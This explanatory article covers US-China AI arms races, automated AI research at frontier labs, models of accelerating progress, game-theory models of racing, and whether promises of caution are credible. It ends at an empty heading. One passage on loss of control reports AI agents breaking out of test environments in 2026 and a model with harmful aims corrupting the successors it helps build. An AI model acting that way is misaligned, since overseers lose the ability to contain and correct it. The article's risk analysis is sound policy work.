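# AI arms races and promises of risk management that are not acted on

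## Automated AI research and the states competing over it

An AI arms race is a competition in which states seek economic or military advantage by having more capable AI systems than their rivals. The United States and China are the main competitors today. A state can gain by moving fast with few safeguards, while a serious accident could harm every country, including those that build no advanced AI. Governments in this position often say that they are managing the risk. Such a statement is easy to make and may persuade a rival to be more careful, so a government has reason to make it whether or not it intends to act. Much of the concern in 2026 is about the automation of AI research, which could make the race much faster and harder for outsiders to follow.

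### What the work consists of

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee model training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

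AI systems are much better at carrying out a task than at choosing one. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People set the goal of that test in advance. In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

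AI research deserves separate attention because the systems it produces can be used to do more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research add to the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better systems. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. It focuses on software because a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years. The paper was published in September 2026, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

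The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of research tasks the models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models, which nobody yet knows.

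The feedback loop between AI models and AI research will not necessarily keep accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model may improve at general tasks without improving at the ones that hold research back, and that more research may fail to produce better models.

### How far it has gone

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

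In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

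OpenAI and Google have been vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying it does so in almost all work that involves code. All of these figures and statements are self-reported and unaudited, and the companies have an interest in seeming to be ahead.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has come closest to providing an outside check. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the benchmark result behind this conclusion, which is that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought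 the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, a number it called very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers cannot check the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

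A doubling is still some way short of self-sustaining progress, in which AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached that threshold, though they think newer systems are probably close. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly as an assistant. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. That need not contradict METR, which had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But METR relied on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent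 growth look faster by comparison.

Staff surveys give far higher numbers and deserve less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is different from a company's. The size of that difference is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress doubles when researchers work about five times faster, while an Anthropic estimate that the essay criticises implies they would need to work closer to 40 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed measure of research automation.

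### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop would accelerate or die down after full automation depends on a quantity that economists call the returns to research effort, r. It measures how much software quality improves for a given increase in research labour. If r is 1.4, doubling the labour eventually yields 1.4 doublings of quality. Once AI systems do all the research, better software in turn means more labour, so the value of r settles what follows:

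- With r below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- With r equal to 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
- With r above 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates, for as long as r stays there.

Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard model of innovation, in which software quality $A$ grows as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

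Here $E$ is effective research labour, $\lambda$ reflects how well extra labour adds up (researchers may duplicate each other's work), and $\beta$ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as quality rises. Under full automation, $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate rises with $A$ only when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently when $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1.

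The values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Their figures average to $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training roughly every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

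This is the source of the claim that AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. That period begins at full automation, which no company has reached. The claim holds only if, from then on, r stays at its estimated level, effective research labour keeps growing in proportion to software quality, and no bottleneck arises in computing power, data or anything else. The result is also sensitive to the inputs, and if the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were half as large, the same formula would give about 32 months.

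There are good reasons to doubt the inputs. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for r extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may be due to hardware, which would make the true r lower. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not set off an explosion. Training runs can already take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a year's progress in five weeks unless developers find ways to keep improving a model without retraining it.

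Other considerations push r up. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher behind the early GPT models. If extra researchers cannot make up for lower quality, a more capable model adds more to research than the formula allows. The 17 months are therefore a poor forecast, but the fact that nobody can rule them out may be enough to influence a government deciding how much a few months' lead might be worth.

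### What could go wrong

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of risk, one of which is that AI capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. In cyber security, defenders may keep up, because AI can speed up their work as much as the attackers'. Defense is harder in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

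Another risk is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice faults and, in time, the expertise to do so. A model with harmful aims could also corrupt the successors it helps build. There is some real-world evidence for this concern, since AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

The remaining risk is that checks on power erode. States, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outperform the rest. A state that turned a modest lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, would escape that restraint, and a rival that saw this coming might strike first or threaten to. A decisive lead would benefit whoever held it while endangering others, unlike runaway systems and engineered viruses, which threaten the leader too.

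The paper concedes that all of this is uncertain. AI may surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general, and the spread of the technology might preserve a balance of power. IFP finds the risks plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate on existing evidence.

### The states and their companies

In the United States, private companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do the research. China's developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two governments set the conditions under which these companies work through law, export controls and the supply of electricity and chips. Most other states have no frontier company and little say over the pace, yet they share the risk. Their options are limited, but IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and on technology that lets one party verify that another is keeping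 an agreement.

The same think tank recommends that Washington tighten its controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the US lead, and use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. The lead is supposed to give the US time to manage the risk. The Chinese government can observe the controls, but it has to trust that the US will use the time as intended.

A state's promise about AI is largely about what its companies will do, so it is worth little if the government cannot see or direct their work. Companies use their newest models internally first, so research could become heavily automated before anyone outside knew. Chan and colleagues warn that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies and that current reporting laws largely do not cover internal use. The US administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

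In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that its models had not reached the early-warning threshold it had set itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official who relied on the public version would have believed that the company was moving more slowly than it was, and could have passed that belief on to a foreign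 government in good faith.

Competition makes this harder to fix. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, and it is stronger for rival states than for rival companies.

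Companies look to governments for what they cannot arrange alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. IFP points out that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and left open what pacing would involve.

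## Why each side gains by ignoring the risk

A government that slows down its own companies makes an immediate sacrifice, but the benefit depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Under some assumptions, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Under others, each state prefers to be careful as long as the other is too. Which case applies depends largely on how bad the two governments think a catastrophe would be.

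### A worked example

The following game is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states are automating AI research, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing. If both states choose alike, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they choose differently, the fast state wins 90% of the time. Haste also makes a catastrophe more likely. The chance is 2% if neither state is fast, 17% if one is and 22% if both are. A catastrophe cancels the prize and costs each state an amount L, whichever of them caused it. With p as the chance of catastrophe and w as the chance of winning, a state can expect

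$$(1-p)\times w\times 100-p\times L$$

If L is 100, a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. Two careful states then get 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 each. A state that goes fast alone gets 0.83 × 90 − 0.17 × 100 = 57.7. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if L = 100 | Payoffs if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 47 each | 43 each |
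| One fast, one careful | 17% | Fast 57.7, careful −8.7 | Fast 23.7, careful −42.7 |
| Both fast | 22% | 17 each | −27 each |

When L is 100, a state gets a higher payoff by going fast, whether its rival is careful (57.7 rather than 47) or fast (17 rather than −8.7). Both states therefore go fast and get 17 each, though each would get 47 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. The race incentive, meaning the gain a party expects from moving faster or with fewer safeguards than its rival, is 10.7 for a state whose rival is careful. Going fast in that case lowers the rival's payoff by 55.7, but a selfish state has no reason to count that loss.

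When L is 300, a state whose rival is careful gets 43 by being careful and 23.7 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, the state gets −42.7 by being careful and −27 by going fast. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. There are two stable outcomes, both careful or both fast, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

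The game changes at the two values of L where being careful and going fast have equal payoffs. Against a careful rival, being careful yields 49 − 0.02L and going fast yields 74.7 − 0.17L, which are equal when L is about 171. Against a fast rival, being careful yields 8.3 − 0.17L and going fast yields 39 − 0.22L, which are equal when L is 614. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 171 and a stag hunt between 171 and 614. Above 614, a state should be careful even if its rival is not. The two values are far apart because starting a race adds 15 percentage points to the danger, while joining one already under way adds only five.

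Each government has to guess L and the probabilities, since there has never been a catastrophe of this kind. With L at 100, a state would no longer want to race alone if it believed that one fast state raised the danger to 23% instead of 17%. Governments may also guess differently. If one believes that L is 300 and the other that it is 100, the second goes fast whatever the other does, and the first, expecting this, goes fast too. One government that doubts the danger is therefore enough to start a race, unless the other fears it enough to stay careful alone.

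In a stag hunt, a state also has to guess how likely its rival is to be careful. It should be careful itself if it puts that chance above about 45% at L = 300, or above about 83% at L = 200. A promise from the rival could raise the state's estimate above the threshold, if there were reason to believe the promise.

### Economic and security advantage

In the example the loser gets nothing, which is too harsh for an economic race and possibly too mild for a military one. A country that comes second economically can still buy or copy the winner's systems and use them in its own hospitals and factories. Security is a matter of relative strength, and a state can be worse off than before even though its own AI has improved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as

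$$U_i = m_i-\psi m_j$$

where $m_i$ is a state's own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and $\psi$ measures how much the rival's strength hurts. If safety work slows development, a state that does more of it loses ground to a rival that keeps racing. The paper concludes that both states cut safety to the minimum they can get away with. But the formula contains no cost of catastrophe at all, so the result holds only for governments that ignore the danger to begin with.

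The worked example can cover both economic and military advantage if the value of losing changes. Suppose the loser of an economic race still gains 60, while the loser of a military race loses 50 because the winner can coerce it.

| Value of losing the race | L above which careful is best against a careful rival | L above which careful is best against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (economic race) | 9 | 186 |
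| 0 (original example) | 171 | 614 |
| −50 (military race) | 307 | 971 |

On these numbers, a purely economic race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a catastrophe would be quite mild. The case for racing rests mostly on fear of what a stronger rival would do.

A lead that compounds adds to that fear. Suppose a careful state starts 4.5 months after its rival because of testing. At the current rate, that is long enough for software quality to double once. Under steady growth, the careful state would stay one doubling behind, with software half as good. Under the accelerating growth estimated earlier, the rival would complete its ninth doubling when the careful state had completed about four, and the rival's software would then be roughly 30 times better. In the worked example, this would raise a state's chance of winning if it alone goes fast. If that chance were 99% instead of 90%, the two values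 of L would rise from 171 to 221 and from 614 to 763.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even the prospect of such growth is destabilising. Writers on international relations since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between powers as a cause of war. AI makes the problem worse because governments cannot count it as they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about which is ahead.

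### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

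The worked example fits this scale because incentives depend on how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe. An L of 100 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and an L of 300 to 0.25. In this sense, becoming more afraid of AI changes a government's incentives in the same way as becoming less hostile to its rival.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and more enmity always does. What surprised Armstrong and his co-authors was the effect of information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

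- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows everyone's

When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety if the gap is small. A team that knows nothing about the field has less reason to gamble, because it cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the 42% risk to about 23%. Increasing the number of ignorant teams from two to five raises their risk from zero to 60%.

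Later work qualifies the finding on information, which, taken at face value, is a reason against openness between rival states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that openness can lead states to compete harder if they learn that they are close, or to relax if they learn that they are far apart. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

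The effect of information about a rival also depends on when a team can act on it. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use this information only to decide how much risk to take. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Information then lets a firm respond when its rival stops cooperating and speeds up. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cooperation on pacing harder to sustain. The case with hidden capabilities seems closer to the present situation, since AI companies use their newest models internally first.

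Fudenberg and Koh find three regions similar to those in the worked example. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen. Under pacing, the leader waits at a chosen distance above the safety level while the follower catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can. The firms in the model care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

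A state's position in the race affects how much risk it will accept. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time and must decide whether to use it now or wait until it is safer. A trailing state with little chance of winning tends to hold back. A state that is nearly level with the leader and very hostile to it is willing to cut corners, and the danger then falls if that state catches up. The paper also finds that safety research can backfire, because states may deploy versions of a safer technology that they would otherwise have left alone. This effect disappears once the technology is safe enough.

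*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the point about laggards. In any single round of its game, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe play is therefore worse for both once the total risk exceeds about 13%. A government that judged each step by its immediate results would not notice this. An idealised game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the experiment's results do not depend on assuming that players calculate perfectly.

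Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the US research organisation RAND, reduce the choice between two countries to one comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

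$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1, the left side is 32. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm is below 32, and mutual restraint is stable if it is above 32. Mutual acceleration is also stable, however great the harm, because both countries bear all of it as soon as one accelerates, and the other can't reduce it by holding back. This assumption about harm is stronger than the one in the worked example, where a second fast state still adds to the danger.

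Governments can revise their choices over time, which often makes cooperation easier. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, patient players can keep cooperating because each can punish the other later for cheating. But the arrival of AGI would end the game, leaving no later round for punishment. Abraham and colleagues therefore use a model in which countries also earn returns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. If the returns from careful development are good and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation can survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other is cheating.

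### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

Restraint is in a state's own interest if it estimates the danger to be high enough, and estimates may already be that high. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this conclusion follows from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that, if they are right, a race would provoke war between great powers, make loss of control more likely and endanger liberal democracy at home. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate if it can trust its rival to do the same, as in a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model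 could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how probable disaster must be before building superintelligence alone becomes a bad bet. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, so the threshold is W/(W + D). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the probability at 10% or more, or said that it is not zero.

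The essay also argues that fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody loses if both sides pause. That is true of an agreement to stop, but not of an agreement to slow down, under which one side still wins eventually, as in the worked example. Stopping also means that both sides give up the prize. At a 17% risk of disaster, the essay's formula makes a pause worthwhile only if disaster is at least about 4.9 times as bad as winning is good. For the slowdown in the worked example, 1.7 times is enough.

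Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the most detailed version of the argument. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium, during which they put safety first. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control costs both states C. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, W, the front-runner's lead, and σ, which measures uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. If its rival has paused, the front-runner prefers to pause when

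$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P_{lose}-1$$

Here $s = 0.85$ is the safety level of a racing state, and $P_{lose}$ is the front-runner's chance of losing if both pause. Similar formulas apply to the laggard and to a state whose rival is racing.

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between equals with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a moratorium becomes stable once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This threshold is close to the 1.7 in the worked example, though the two models differ in several ways. Once a loss of control is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sacrificing safety for speed then gives a less certain benefit.

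The results are less encouraging if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. With σ at 0.1, the leader would always pause if the laggard did, and would pause regardless once C passed about 1.4. The laggard would not pause until C passed about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard has to be more frightened than the leader for a moratorium to hold, so if the United States is ahead, a moratorium depends heavily on how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is.

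Roussel and colleagues concede that current conditions still favour racing, but they argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the first international AI summit and the new safety institutes. This is the weakest part of the paper, because most of the evidence shows only that people said they were worried, which is easy to do, and little of it shows what governments would give up. President Trump had rescinded the Biden order at the start of his second term, more than a year before the paper appeared. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

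The 15% is also uncertain, because it comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. A leader's interests can also differ from the state's. Roussel and colleagues note that a US president faces an election every four years, so a leader may prefer an early success to a policy whose benefits arrive after they leave office.

### Whether there is a race to win

All of these models assume that coming first is worth something, which Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no comparable finish line. A lead would be permanent only if the winner used it to conquer or disable its rival, and officials who talk about winning rarely admit to wanting that.

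They also argue that AI knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later China's DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader that speeds up may therefore also speed up its rivals. There is also little sign of a lasting economic advantage, since customers switch easily between models.

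Some technologies have stayed in few hands for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that these depend on factories and manufacturing skill, whereas AI advances spread through papers, software and people who change jobs. Their reply is less convincing for the computing power AI runs on, and they accept that chips and electricity could support a longer lead.

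Suppose, in the worked example, that they are right and a state that goes fast alone wins only 60% of the time, because its rival soon catches up. The danger is as large as before, but the state gains much less by ignoring it, so being careful is the better reply to a careful rival once L exceeds about 5. With L at 100, the state would get 32.8 by going fast and 47 by being careful.

The best reply to this objection is that AI could begin to improve itself. A four-month delay matters more when progress is accelerating than when it is steady. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies usually show diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would limit progress, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The evidence on returns to research does not settle the matter. Copying gives rivals some protection, but they cannot easily copy a system they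 have never seen, and a developer could keep its best models to itself during the months that matter most.

Even a large lead might have limited military value. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons on the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse against real defences. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, and losing would be less terrible than advocates of racing believe.

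Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that governments act on their beliefs about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming first strike may still attack to prevent it. US officials talk as though there is a race to win. Arbel and Tokson quote the White House's AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who said that the US must accept the risk of imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully do what people intend) because moving too slowly is riskier. In the worked example, this corresponds to a low estimate of L.

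Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster and more open race would reduce the greatest risk, which is a long period during which states do not know how close their rivals are to AGI. Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems improve. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open as well as fast, and competitors have strong reasons to keep secrets. Still, her concern about miscalculation is a good reason to doubt that a slower but more secretive race would be safer.

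Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If they are right, American haste is partly a response to a race that China has not joined, and it could push China into joining. Arbel and Tokson describe how this would happen, with each government treating the other's investment as a threat and investing more in reply. Each new round of spending then looks like proof that the race was real.

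## When a promise to be careful carries information

A promise to be careful can prevent a race only if it changes what the rival expects. It carries more information the more likely sincere states are to make it than insincere ones. In the worked example with L at 300, a state should be careful if it puts the chance of a careful rival above about 45%. Suppose it starts at 40% and then hears its rival promise to be careful, as every rival that intends to be careful would. If every rival that intends to go fast would make the same promise, the estimate stays at 40% and the state goes fast. If only half of them would, the estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%, and the state is careful.

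*Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, uses "pooling" for cases where all types of sender send the same signal and "separating" for cases where different types send different signals. A careful government would like to distinguish itself from a reckless one, but the reckless one would rather send the same signal as the careful one.

### Cheap talk

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define cheap talk as messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be verified. They disagree both with economists who think such messages are worthless and with those who assume they lead people to the best available outcome. Talk can matter because listeners react to it, and a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests may lose by misleading them. But if everyone expects talk to be meaningless, ignoring it is always rational, so two governments that dismiss each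 other's statements can make them worthless.

How much a sender can convey to a receiver depends on how closely their interests agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a government knows how dangerous a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rival initially thinks every value is equally likely. The government wants the rival to believe that the danger is 0.1 greater than it is, so that the rival slows down but does not panic. The rival cannot trust an exact figure, because the government would add 0.1, and would add 0.2 if it expected the rival to subtract 0.1. But the government can credibly choose between two vague messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high"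 for anything above. The rival then assumes the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the true danger is 0.2, the government wants the rival to believe 0.3, and "low" comes closer to that than "high" does. If the true danger is 0.3, the government wants the rival to believe 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so 0.3 is the boundary. If the government wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no boundary would make the messages credible, and the rival should ignore them.

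A vague warning in a diplomatic statement can be credible where a precise one would not be, so vague language does not prove bad faith.

A promise, unlike a warning, concerns what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for it. A promise is self-committing if its maker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if its maker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. If two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", the promise passes both tests. The speaker will want to go there once the friend is on the way, and would have no reason to name that restaurant if planning to go elsewhere.

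### Aumann's argument

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise can be uninformative even if keeping it would be in its maker's interest. Applied to two states developing AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each state is better off if its rival is careful, whatever it plans to do itself.
2. A state that plans to go fast therefore wants its rival to believe a promise of care, and so does a state that plans to be careful.
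3. Both make the promise.
4. The rival learns nothing from it and should do what it would have done anyway.

The payoffs in the worked example bear out the first step in both games.

| | L = 100 (prisoner's dilemma) | L = 300 (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| What a careful state gains if its rival is careful and not fast | 55.7 | 85.7 |
| What a fast state gains if its rival is careful and not fast | 40.7 | 50.7 |
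| What a state gains by keeping its promise to a careful rival | −10.7 | 19.3 |

The promise is not self-signalling in either game because the first two rows are positive throughout. The bottom row shows how the games differ. With L at 300, a state that has persuaded its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, so the promise is self-committing. With L at 100, the state does better by breaking its promise, and the rival would go fast even if it believed the promise. Talk therefore has no effect on what selfish states should do in a prisoner's dilemma.

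Aumann's conclusion about the stag hunt is more open to dispute. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Aumann held that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether the speaker makes the promise before or after deciding what to do. A speaker who has already decided is only trying to influence the listener, but one who has yet to decide and expects to be believed does best to keep the promise. A government that promises care after approving the budget for a faster programme is closer to the speaker who has already decided.

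### Tests in the laboratory

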